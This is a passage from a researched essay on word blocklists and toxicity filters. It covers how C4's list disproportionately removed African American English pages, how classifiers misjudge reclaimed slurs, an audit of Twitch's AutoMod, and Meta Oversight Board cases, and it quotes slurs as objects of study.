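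Some common entries catch real abuse, which is partly why they stay on the lists. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects sentences containing words that often appear on blocklists. In its examples, "raped" appears in a wish that a group of prisoners be raped, and "sodomy" in a tirade against gay people. But "gays" appears in a remark about whether gay people have enough political power, and "violence" in a condemnation of violence. A vendor would have to review each entry separately to see that there are good reasons to keep "sodomy" and hardly any to keep "gays".

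The incentives discourage that work. If a vendor keeps a harmless word on its list, a few users get an unexplained refusal, and most of them never complain. If it deletes the word and the product then generates something ugly with it, the vendor may be named in a headline. Adding an entry is therefore safer for whoever maintains the list, and deleting one earns them little credit. Google's response to The Markup fits this account, since Google added entries after seeing evidence that its list was inconsistent.

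A vendor could give each blocklist entry an owner, a reason and a date after which it lapses unless someone renews it. Expiry dates would suit words that a company blocks during a crisis, and YouTube says that some of its blocks are temporary. They would suit long-established slurs less well, since staff would soon be renewing those entries without reading them.

### Lists that nobody outside has seen

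In these cases, large, well-funded companies put harmless and politically sensitive words on their blocklists. The lists that became public are not a random sample, so they don't establish how common the practice is.

If reporters write about a list only when they find something odd on it, every list in the news will contain odd entries, whether one hidden list in ten has them or nine in ten. The same selection affects which entries are quoted from a list. The five Copilot entries that NYU names are less than half a percent of the 1,170. The rest might be mostly slurs, or might include hundreds more words like "liberal", and readers can't tell which from five striking examples.

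It is hard to guess whether hidden lists are better or worse than public ones. Shutterstock gave its list away with a joke about Scrabble, and a vendor with paying customers may well take more care. AWS keeps updating its profanity list, while Shutterstock has let its own go out of date. But anyone can read Shutterstock's list and point out a bad entry.

Errors are also more likely to come to light when they affect large or well-organised groups. Millions of people care about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, and many of them were searching for it on the same day. Four organisations with staff and contacts supplied The Markup's terms. A word that matters to a few thousand speakers of a minority language has neither that many people searching for it nor such organisations to report it, so errors involving such words are probably under-represented in the cases above.

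Google's list has become harder to study. When The Markup began its investigation, Google Ads responded differently to blocked terms and to nonsense, so the reporters could tell that "Black Lives Matter" was blocked. For terms Google blocked later, it returned the same response as for nonsense. An advertiser who searches for one of these terms sees no suggestions and may reasonably conclude that YouTube has no related videos.

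## Do word lists remove minority dialects more often?

A blocklist shows which words a company objected to, but how much of anyone's speech it removes depends on how often people use those words. To measure the loss, researchers need the same text before and after filtering. They rarely have both, but they do for C4, Google's corpus. Dodge and colleagues released it alongside a version that went through every cleaning step except the blocklist, so any page that appears only in that version is one the blocklist removed.

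They then had to sort about 395 million pages by dialect. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who had written each page, so they scored the language instead, using a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built the model from 59.2 million tweets sent from known US locations in 2013.

Blodgett and colleagues looked up the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages across each user's tweets. The model then learned four vocabularies from the words most common among users from different kinds of neighbourhood. It estimates how much of a new text belongs to each vocabulary. Dodge and colleagues labelled each page with the highest-scoring variety.

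| Variety of English | Pages the list removed | Share of the pages that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The list removed AAE pages at nearly seven times the rate of white-aligned pages. Because white-aligned pages were so common, they still made up about 96 percent of the pages it removed. Someone who read a random sample of the deleted pages would see very little AAE and could easily miss the disparity.

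Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Data Caricatures*. They counted 447,032 AAE pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 percent. That is a little below the original figure but still several times the average for the whole corpus. But they used the same blocklist and dialect model, so their count would repeat any mistake in how the model labels pages.

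### A dialect model trained on tweets

The model works well on tweets. It identified spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" as strong signs of AAE. Linguists had documented the habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", long before Twitter existed, and it appeared about 12 times as often in the tweets the model matched with Black neighbourhoods as in the white-aligned tweets.

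The model does much worse on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to read pages that the model had labelled as AAE. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the pages that the model rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 percent of those it rated at least 90 percent likely. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

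The readers thought that 51 percent of the pages with real features of AAE in the filtered corpus were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. So perhaps a fifth of the pages labelled AAE were AAE written by native speakers. The 42 percent figure applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods, which is a much looser category.

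The figure for Hispanic-aligned English deserves even less weight. Blodgett and colleagues left that category out of their dialect collections because they were unsure what the model had learned. For example, the model had put Spanish words in the Asian category, along with words from other foreign languages.

A more serious problem with using this model to test a blocklist is that both may react to the same words. The model considers words one at a time, and its markers of AAE include the disguised swear words "bxtch" and "axx". The form of the N-word that ends in "a" is on C4's list and is also far more common in Black-aligned tweets. A page containing it is more likely to get the AAE label, and the filter will delete the page if it finds the word. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, warned that this overlap might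 have inflated their own results, which relied on the same model.

The overlap could greatly inflate the measured removal rate. Suppose AAE speakers write 1,000 pages, and 100 of them contain a listed word. The dialect model recognises 60 of those 100, because the listed word is itself a clue to the dialect, but only 90 of the other 900. The list then removes 40 percent of the recognised pages (60 of 150), but only 10 percent of all the pages AAE speakers wrote.

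The evidence suggests that this effect exaggerates the gap but doesn't create it. Deas and colleagues also ran a tool that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All of them were less common in the filtered pages than in the unfiltered ones. A list of swear words contains none of these constructions, so the overlap in vocabulary is less likely to explain this result. The test isn't fully independent of the dialect model, which the researchers used, with a looser threshold, to choose which pages to search.

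In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested trained classifiers, not word lists. They first sorted tweets with the dialect model, which they describe as "a lexical detector", and found that one classifier was about 2.1 times as likely to label an AAE tweet offensive as a white-aligned one. To avoid relying on the model, they then tested the classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. It was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. Part of the drop is unsurprising, since many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. If the gap in C4 would shrink in a similar way, the true difference between dialects is smaller than 42 to 6 but still substantial.

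Before applying the blocklist, Google's pipeline for C4 dropped every page that a language detector was less than 99 percent sure was in English. Blodgett and colleagues found that such detectors perform worse on AAE, so this step may have removed some of the pages most characteristic of the dialect, which the 42 percent doesn't include.

### How many removals were mistakes?

The removal rates include pages that Google had good reason to leave out. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, religion, gaming or infant care.

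The other 69 percent were not necessarily mistakes. Some of the clusters contained hate speech, which the list was also meant to remove. A cluster's topic also describes only its typical page, and a page about gaming can still contain a lot of abuse.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns that match identity words, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white", and measured how closely each went with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

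$$\log\frac{P(\text{word and removal})}{P(\text{word})\times P(\text{removal})}$$

A word's score is zero if pages containing it are removed at the average rate and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity.

The researchers then read a small sample of the removed pages. They judged that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. If they read 50 pages for each word, these figures represent 11 and 18 pages, and the true shares could plausibly be 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and 24 to 50 percent for "gay". The sample shows that such mistakes were common, but it is too small to show that they were more common for one word than the other.

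These are shares of removed pages, not false-positive rates. Dodge and colleagues didn't report a similar check for each dialect, so it is unclear how many of the removed AAE pages were acceptable. A defender of the list could argue that AAE pages contained more obscenity and that the list treated acceptable pages in both dialects equally.

The removal rates make it hard to believe that the list has the same false-positive rate for both dialects. Suppose every page the list kept was acceptable, and so were half of the white-aligned pages it removed. The false-positive rate for white-aligned English would then be about 3.2 percent. For AAE to have the same rate, fewer than 5 percent of the removed AAE pages could have been acceptable. Whatever share of the removed white-aligned pages we assume was acceptable, the share for AAE would have to be about one-eleventh as large for the rates to match.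 Some difference is likely, since the readers in *Data Caricatures* found more inappropriate pages in the unfiltered AAE sample than in the filtered one, but an elevenfold difference would be extraordinary.

Song lyrics account for only a small part of the loss, even though hip-hop uses many listed words and websites copy lyrics in bulk. Deas and colleagues could not match every song, but they found that nearly 15 percent of AAE pages overlapped substantially with known hip-hop lyrics before the blocklist was applied, and 12 percent afterwards. If those shares apply to the page counts above, the list removed about half of the pages with lyrics and 35 percent of the rest.

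The readers also judged that 28.9 percent of the AAE texts the list didn't remove were inappropriate for a language model to produce. Many of those texts used misspellings such as "fuk" or replaced letters with asterisks. The readers agreed only slightly about which texts were inappropriate, so that percentage is rough.

### Vocabulary or grammar?

A list of single words cannot detect grammar, so any difference in how often it removes each dialect must come from how often its speakers use the listed words.

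Davidson and colleagues counted two such words in tweets. The form of the N-word ending in "a" appeared in about 2.25 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The dialect model may have exaggerated these differences too, but the first difference is so large that a single blocklist entry could account for much of the gap in C4. Tweets in Blodgett's collection average about ten words. A page made of 24 such tweets, chosen independently, would contain that form of the N-word 42 percent of the time if the tweets were Black-aligned and 3.5 percent if they were white-aligned. Real pages aren't strings of tweets, and the exact match with C4's 42 percent is a coincidence.

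Grammar can still matter indirectly, by making a listed word part of an ordinary sentence. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", where "his ass" acts as a pronoun and needn't be an insult. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran C4's list over recent web pages, "ass" was one of the five words it matched most often. Whoever listed it probably had an insult or a body part in mind, but the entry also catches this common way of referring to people.

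In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that some classifiers had not learned the difference, though in principle a classifier could. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from a Google sister company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent. One classifier that the researchers trained themselves wrongly labelled 46 percent of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9 percent of inoffensive white-aligned tweets.

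They traced part of the problem to the people who labelled the training examples. When they told workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the workers became less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. The original labels therefore probably marked some harmless tweets as offensive, and a classifier that repeated those mistakes would have been scored as correct.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of swearing and grammar. They took roughly 6,000 AAE tweets containing swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". They then ran two classifiers on both versions.

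| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, "offensive" | 96% | 64% |
| First classifier, "hate" | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Second classifier, "abusive" | 68% | 51% |
| Second classifier, "hate" | 28% | 5.5% |

To test grammar, they searched 50,000 AAE tweets for phrases such as "he be", "they done" and "don't never". These constructions seemed to make almost no difference to the first classifier's results. It labelled 25 to 29 percent of the matching tweets offensive, depending on the type of construction, compared with 28 percent of all the tweets.

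The result for swear words is more convincing than the one for grammar. Harris and colleagues chose tweets that the dialect model rated as almost certainly AAE, so their grammar test compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. It shows that "he be" is no riskier than the rest of the dialect, but not whether the dialect's grammar as a whole raises a tweet's score. Testing that would require comparing each tweet with a version in standard English, which the researchers recommend as a next step.

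Swearing doesn't explain everything either, because the first classifier still called 64 percent of the tweets offensive after rewording, more than twice the rate for the full set. Some swear words had survived, though. In a check of 50 tweets, the replacement had worked properly in only 78 percent. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment and broadly confirmed its result, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which replacement words they used.

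Davidson and colleagues compared Black-aligned tweets with white-aligned ones, which Harris and colleagues did not do. One of their classifiers labelled Black-aligned tweets offensive 2.65 times as often as white-aligned ones. Among tweets that all contained the N-word form ending in "a", the ratio fell to 1.2, and for a few labels the gap reversed. Among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier was still 2.7 times as likely to label Black-aligned tweets hate speech as white-aligned ones. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six scoring methods while controlling for grammar and meaning, and still found bias in most of them.

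A blocklist would show no gap on the same test, because it would block every tweet containing the word. This makes a list's dialect gap easier to fix than a classifier's, since the owner can find the few entries responsible and delete them. But deleting an entry unblocks the word for everyone. Although white-aligned tweets in Davidson's data were much less likely to contain the N-word form, there were 13 times as many of them overall, so they made up nearly half of the tweets containing it.

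### Which training sets still use word lists?

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text for training. It is hard to tell how many developers followed this advice. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and training data, and found that the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others did not mention filtering harmful text from their training data. Those developers may have used a word list, a classifier or no filter.

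Some recent developers do describe their lists. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German-first language model for phones, used the German and English versions of the list that C4 used. Its filter removes a text only if the proportion of profane words exceeds a limit, which helps with the length problem described earlier. A limit of 1 percent would keep most long pages by a writer who uses one listed word in 200. Short texts would still be at risk of removal, since one listed word is 10 percent of a ten-word post.

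Other developers now apply word lists to a page's web address instead of its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an early version, which scores each address by the number and severity of the listed words it contains, and also blocks 4.6 million sites outright. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, reports that filtering addresses with word lists from two earlier projects removed about 1 percent of its pages. *FLUX* (2026) uses three lists for addresses. One matches only whole words, another matches strings inside longer words, and the third rejects a page only after two matches.

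Checking web addresses against a word list should remove much less dialect writing, because people rarely put "his ass" in a web address. It instead puts at risk sites whose names contain a listed string. A filter that looks inside longer words could reject every page of such a site, including pages with no offensive language. None of these three documents reports removal rates by dialect when describing the address filters.

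Moving away from blocklists doesn't guarantee that more AAE survives. According to Deas and colleagues, the dialect model labelled 0.12 percent of RefinedWeb's pages as AAE, compared with 0.07 percent of C4's. But the figure was 0.03 percent for FineWeb, another large corpus that also filters addresses. These corpora differ in many other ways, and trained filters may remove as much AAE as a word list does. Deas and colleagues tested 16 trained filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned text. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a developer that filters harmful web text with a language model's score instead of a word list, which might help or harm AAE.

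Which people these filters affect also depends on what the developer is trying to remove. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, which explains some of the gender gap reported earlier. Their other list was meant to catch hate speech, yet its most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences.

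Lists can also target subjects other than obscenity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about dangerous AI with a list that included "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers wanted to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while losing less than a tenth of the training data. The list also caught documents about biology, software and military affairs. A developer who insists on missing nothing has to accept losing unrelated documents, and those will come from whichever writers use the listed words.

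Some of this research also uses secret lists. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched training data for the words on C4's list and for slurs from a multilingual dictionary. The dictionary's terms of use forbid publishing it, so readers can check only the words from C4's list.

### Other Englishes and other languages

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States. The dialect model has four categories based on the American census and none for Nigerian, Indian or Scottish English, so it has to sort those varieties into the categories it has. Deas and colleagues found a passage in Hawaiian Creole among the pages the model had labelled as AAE. The C4 results therefore can't show whether the list removes pages by writers in Lagos more often than pages by writers in Boston. Very few of C4's pages come from servers in Nigeria or Pakistan, but that count covers the finished corpus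 and doesn't isolate the blocklist's effect.

The best-known case outside English is the Arabic word "shaheed". It is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, crimes and wars, and it has passed into many other languages spoken by Muslims. Meta assumed the word always expressed praise, so it removed posts that applied it to anyone the company had designated as dangerous. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, said in an advisory opinion that "shaheed" had led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other single word or phrase.

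The Board concluded that the rule restricted far too much speech, including news reporting and academic discussion. It asked Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta agreed in July 2024 to change its approach.

The rule depended on whom the word described as well as on the word itself. But it assigned the word a single meaning regardless of what the speaker intended, the same mistake a blocklist makes with "ass". The opinion is strong evidence that the rule removed legitimate speech on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of a disparate effect, because it doesn't compare the share of acceptable Arabic posts that Meta removed with the share for another language. "Shaheed" could also have topped the count partly because people use it so often.

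### A deleted page and a blocked message

Removing a page from training data causes a different harm than blocking someone's speech. When Google dropped a page from C4, the page stayed online where readers could still find it, so the author lost nothing immediately.

Any damage comes later and mostly affects people who use models trained on the data. Dodge and colleagues argue that such models will work less well for minority speakers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training one model with the blocklist and another without it. AAE made up only about 0.11 percent of the pages before the list removed any, so a model trained without the blocklist would still have had very little of the dialect to learn from. One effect is visible in Google's T5 model, which has no single unit for the word "sex" and processes it as "s" followed by "ex" because Google built its vocabulary from the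 filtered text.

When a message is blocked, its sender may immediately lose a reply from a doctor's chatbot or a place in a conversation. C4's removal rates are a poor guide to how often chat messages are blocked, because web pages are much longer.

Suppose a chat filter blocks only the N-word form ending in "a", and two people each send 50 messages a day. At the average rates in Davidson's tweet counts, the filter would block about one message a day from the Black-aligned writer and about one every two weeks from the white-aligned writer.

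## What happens to reclaimed slurs and affirming speech?

When a chat filter blocks a Black writer for greeting a friend with a form of the N-word, it enforces a rule that exists largely to protect Black people. Gay men, lesbians, transgender people and Dalits (members of India's most marginalised castes) face the same problem when they reclaim slurs used against them.

A blocklist blocks a slur no matter who uses it. Popa-Wyatt argues in *Reclamation* that the speaker matters because a slur is a move in a conversation, in which the speaker takes a dominant role and assigns the target a subordinate one. A stranger who shouts a slur for lesbians at a woman from a car does this, but she does not when she jokingly calls herself the same word.

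Knowing the speaker's identity would help a filter, but it would not settle every case. People can use a slur cruelly against members of their own group. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) show in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders sometimes reclaim a slur too.

### The same sentence from two speakers

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker matters. They picked 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a possibly harmless way, but a toxicity classifier had scored the tweet as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each tweet with each of eight words in turn, ranging from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to slurs that remain taboo.

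Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting sentences, with two assigned to each sentence. Each annotator judged a sentence twice, first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then supposing that the author did not. They rated 15.5 percent of the sentences harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4 percent if an outsider had. A blocklist containing the eight words would block every sentence in both cases. Up to 85 percent of those blocks would be mistakes if insiders wrote all the sentences, compared with up to 18 percent if outsiders did.

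Part of that gap comes from the instructions Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators. Using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority counted as harmful when an outsider did it. Only two criteria, causing fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone. The annotators also considered how the slur was used. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted a slur or argued against it, and they objected more often to insiders who applied the word to someone else.

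The choice of slur explained at most 5 percent of the variation in their judgements, so for these sentences a vendor could not fix the list by deleting the milder entries and keeping the harsher ones. The choice of slur would probably matter more in real conversations. The experiment put all eight words into the same sentences, but people use "queer" in friendly sentences far more often than most of the others.

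Trained systems can make the same mistake as a list, as researchers noticed early on with drag queens. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined tools that score text for toxicity. They drew on linguists' work on "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people trade partly to cope with hostility. Dorn and colleagues recount how the tool that moderated comments at the New York Times rated tweets by contestants on the TV show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists, who can write politely.

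Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models that were current in 2023, and the five systems still had this problem to some extent. GPT-3.5 flagged 97 percent of the insiders' sentences that the annotators had judged harmful, but only 18 percent of the sentences it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply that it also flagged about four in five of the sentences the annotators had not judged harmful, which is only a little better than a word list.

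Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on 464 sentences whose wording made the author's membership of the group clear, for example by calling the group "us". That comparison is somewhat misleading. The published rates suggest that only about 15 of these sentences were harmful, so even a fairly good model would have raised mostly false alarms. The same rates imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60 percent of the acceptable sentences in this set, compared with about 80 percent of acceptable sentences overall. Cues such as "us" apparently did reduce wrongful flagging, but an error rate of roughly 60 percent on harmless sentences is still poor.

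Of the models tested, Meta's LLaMA 2 improved the most when the researchers told it that the author was an insider and gave it four worked examples. The share of acceptable sentences it flagged fell from about 70 percent to about 20 percent. Few chat filters have that much information about an author. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a newer system, built to recognise reclaimed slurs, that still confuses them with other uses of slurs in English, Spanish and Italian.

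### What Twitch's AutoMod caught

Twitch, the live-streaming site, permits some otherwise prohibited words when people use them "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" and the intent is clear. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested whether AutoMod, the site's chat filter, applies that exception. This was part of a much larger black-box audit, in which they sent messages to the filter and studied the results without seeing how it worked internally.

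The researchers set up channels that nobody outside the team could see. One automated account posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's reports on the messages it held back. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the accounts, and the team needed at least 30.

AutoMod has separate filters for misogyny and for abuse based on disability, on sexuality and gender, and on race, ethnicity and religion. Each has five settings, from off to maximum. For the main test, the researchers set all four filters to maximum and used messages from four existing collections that earlier researchers had sorted into hateful and acceptable messages.

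| Collection | Contents | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minorities generated by the language model GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from hate groups and their followers, mostly without open abuse | 6% | 3% |
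| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod caught hateful and acceptable messages at the same rate on DynaHate, a collection that is unusually hard because its writers were trying to cause mistakes. AutoMod's mistakes were linked to swear words. The researchers used a language model to look for these words and found them in nearly three-quarters of the acceptable DynaHate messages that AutoMod caught. Across three of the collections, about 90 percent of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained none.

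Shukla and colleagues tested how slurs affect AutoMod's filtering, using 110 hateful posts that it had let through. After checking that none contained a slur, they replaced the name of the group in each post, such as "Black people", with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110. This was correct, since the posts had been hateful all along, but it caught them only after the slurs were added. Because every post was hateful, the test doesn't show how AutoMod treats slurs used between friends.

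To test harmless messages, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases that are not slurs and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write ten affirming, educational or neutral sentences using each one. One sentence was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", and another warned people about the terrorist group ISIS. AutoMod caught 89.5 percent of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5 percent at its maximum.

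The researchers took phrases from SBIC, a collection of largely offensive posts, and had a machine write a sentence around each one, so those rates don't describe ordinary chat. AutoMod caught only 9 percent of the acceptable posts in SBIC itself. The rate for a channel where people often talk about being gay would probably fall somewhere between those rates and 9 percent, but the audit doesn't show where. AutoMod often failed to apply Twitch's exception even when there was little doubt about a sentence's intent.

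The audit cannot show how AutoMod decides which messages to block. Twitch says it uses machine learning, and streamers can add their own blocklist. In several tests, AutoMod behaved much like a blocklist. For example, it missed many sensitive words when their spelling was slightly changed, although it recognised most disguised forms of the N-word.

Shukla and colleagues also conclude that AutoMod ignores the rest of the conversation. They sent 100 hateful messages, of which it caught 35, then sent them again mixed with 100 acceptable ones, and it caught the same 35. Their conclusion is probably correct, but this is weak evidence for it, because unrelated pleasantries shouldn't affect how even a context-aware filter treats a hateful message. A better test would stage an exchange between two friends and check whether AutoMod allows a slur in the reply.

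### The messages that vanished

Some messages never reached AutoMod. They did not appear in the chat, and AutoMod did not report holding them. The researchers noticed a discrepancy in their records, then sent some of the missing messages by hand to confirm that Twitch was dropping them.

Most of these messages contained particular slurs. The two common forms of the N-word appeared in them nearly 800 times. Shukla and colleagues infer that Twitch runs a sitewide blocklist before any channel's own filters. They could not see such a list, and Twitch's AutoMod documentation does not describe this stage, but a list is the simplest explanation.

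The stage kept removing messages when the researchers turned AutoMod off. A streamer with a mostly Black audience would therefore have no AutoMod setting that let viewers greet each other with the N-word, as they do elsewhere. This is an inference, because the audit did not send friendly messages containing the word, but a blocklist would treat friendly and hostile messages the same way.

The hidden stage also protects some groups more than others. When the researchers sent hateful messages from SBIC and DynaHate with the race, ethnicity and religion filter off, the hidden stage accounted for 37.4 percent of the detections of anti-Black hate, compared with 8.6 percent for hate against Muslims and 6.1 percent for hate against Jews. These shares would presumably be smaller with the filter on, because it would catch some messages that the hidden stage missed.

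Missing entries may explain the difference, but people may also attack Muslims and Jews more often through stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which don't require slurs. If that is true of these collections, even a complete list of slurs for every group would catch more of the anti-Black messages. The researchers suggest that bias in the list contributes, but they would need to compare messages with similar numbers of slurs to separate the two causes.

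Blocking a slur removes both abuse and reclaimed uses of the word. Listing the N-word spares Black viewers some abuse, but it also deletes messages in which Black speakers use the word with each other. A group whose slurs are missing from the list keeps its reclaimed words but gets less protection. If Twitch added more slurs against Jews and Muslims, protection would be more equal, but the filter would also start removing posts in which they discuss the abuse they receive.

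### Five reviews of one Instagram post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, combines lists of slurs with human moderators, who can read a caption. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures that each showed an Arabic insult for men with "effeminate mannerisms". The writer explained in the caption that they had been called one of these words, did not condone the words, and wanted to take away their power.

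According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), other users reported the post three times, and five moderators reviewed it. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it again after a new report, and the fifth upheld that removal. All five were fluent in Arabic. The post came back only because a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it.

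Three of the five moderators misjudged a post that stated its purpose in plain words. Meta could not explain why, because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. The slur list probably contributed, since Meta attributed the removal to a listed word. Lists can also help hostile users get posts removed. The owner of the account told the Board that homophobic trolls reported its posts in bulk, and a report is more likely to succeed when the post contains a word that moderators are told to remove.

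The Board called the removal a clear error because Meta's rules allow people to use slurs about themselves, in an empowering way, or to condemn the slurs. One entry on the slur list was also doubtful. After the Board took the case, Meta removed "zamel", probably the best known of the words, from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not tell whether Meta did this as part of a routine review or because the Board had taken the case.

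The Board recommended that Meta translate its moderators' instructions into Arabic and explain publicly how it creates, enforces, and audits its slur lists. It did not ask Meta to publish the lists themselves.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta refused to translate the instructions, arguing that all its moderators were fluent in English and that translations would lag behind frequent changes. Meta said regional teams propose a word for the lists after studying how people use it locally, and must collect at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. Policy staff then assess the proposal, followed by the public policy and communications teams. Meta audits the lists every year and asks outside organisations for advice.

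Meta discloses far more about its slur list than AWS or Microsoft does about its managed profanity list, and the process it describes is more careful than the copying behind many public lists. But Meta also said that when a post contains a listed slur and the context is unclear, it errs towards treating the post as a violation.

That default works against the most ordinary reclaimed speech, because friends who greet each other with a slur don't explain why they are using it, as an activist might in a caption. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) includes a Facebook comment from Ecuador in which someone affectionately called a friend "my cholo", a word historically used to insult Indigenous and mixed-race people. Meta removed the comment, then restored it after the Board asked.

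Meta made the same mistake with the other four posts in that decision:

- In Greece, a drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe her own walk and clothes in a podcast interview.
- In Germany, a gay man filmed himself in Berlin and joked in Turkish, with a similar slur, about shocking other Turkish speakers.
- In the United States, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's lyrics by replacing the N-word with "cracker".
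- In India, a video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the 19th century. "Chamar" is also a caste slur, so nobody could give the hero's full name without using a listed word.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) shows how removing a post can harm the person who wrote it. An American drag performer had used a variant of a slur for gay men as a proud self-description in an English-language post. The performer relied on the post to get more bookings. The Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns a Brazilian post that was not in English. Meta removed an image that contained no slur, though a slur did appear in two other images in the same series.

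These decisions do not show how often Meta makes such errors. The Board chose the cases from users' appeals, and in each of these recent ones Meta had already admitted the mistake. In September 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish the results of its accuracy checks in a form that allowed comparison across languages. Meta had not shared the data by June 2026. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether these five mistaken removals are among a few dozen or many thousands.

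A slur list can also become outdated as usage changes. In January 2024 Meta added "tugeges" to its slur list, understanding it as an insult to the intelligence of the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. By then, according to experts consulted for the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), Kenyans were also using it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. In early 2025 an automated system found the word in a comment about an endorsement, removed the comment and put a strike on the writer's account. A human moderator rejected the writer's appeal.

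Meta took "tugeges" off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the writer posted it. That year's audit began after the word had come off, so it is impossible to know whether it would have caught the error. In its reply, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), Meta pointed to a short course that lets users erase a first strike. The course may help people who misunderstood a rule, but it is an odd remedy for someone who was right about what the word meant.

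### The case for blocking slurs anyway

Many people who have been the target of a slur would rather not see it, whoever writes it. The Oversight Board accepts that slurs can intimidate people and discourage them from speaking, especially when nothing in the post signals a friendly use. Organisations it consulted about the Arabic case added that some people will still hear a word as an insult whatever the speaker intends. A statement by the board of the Oregon Country Fair (2026), an American arts festival, rejects racial slurs regardless of the speaker's "intent or identity".

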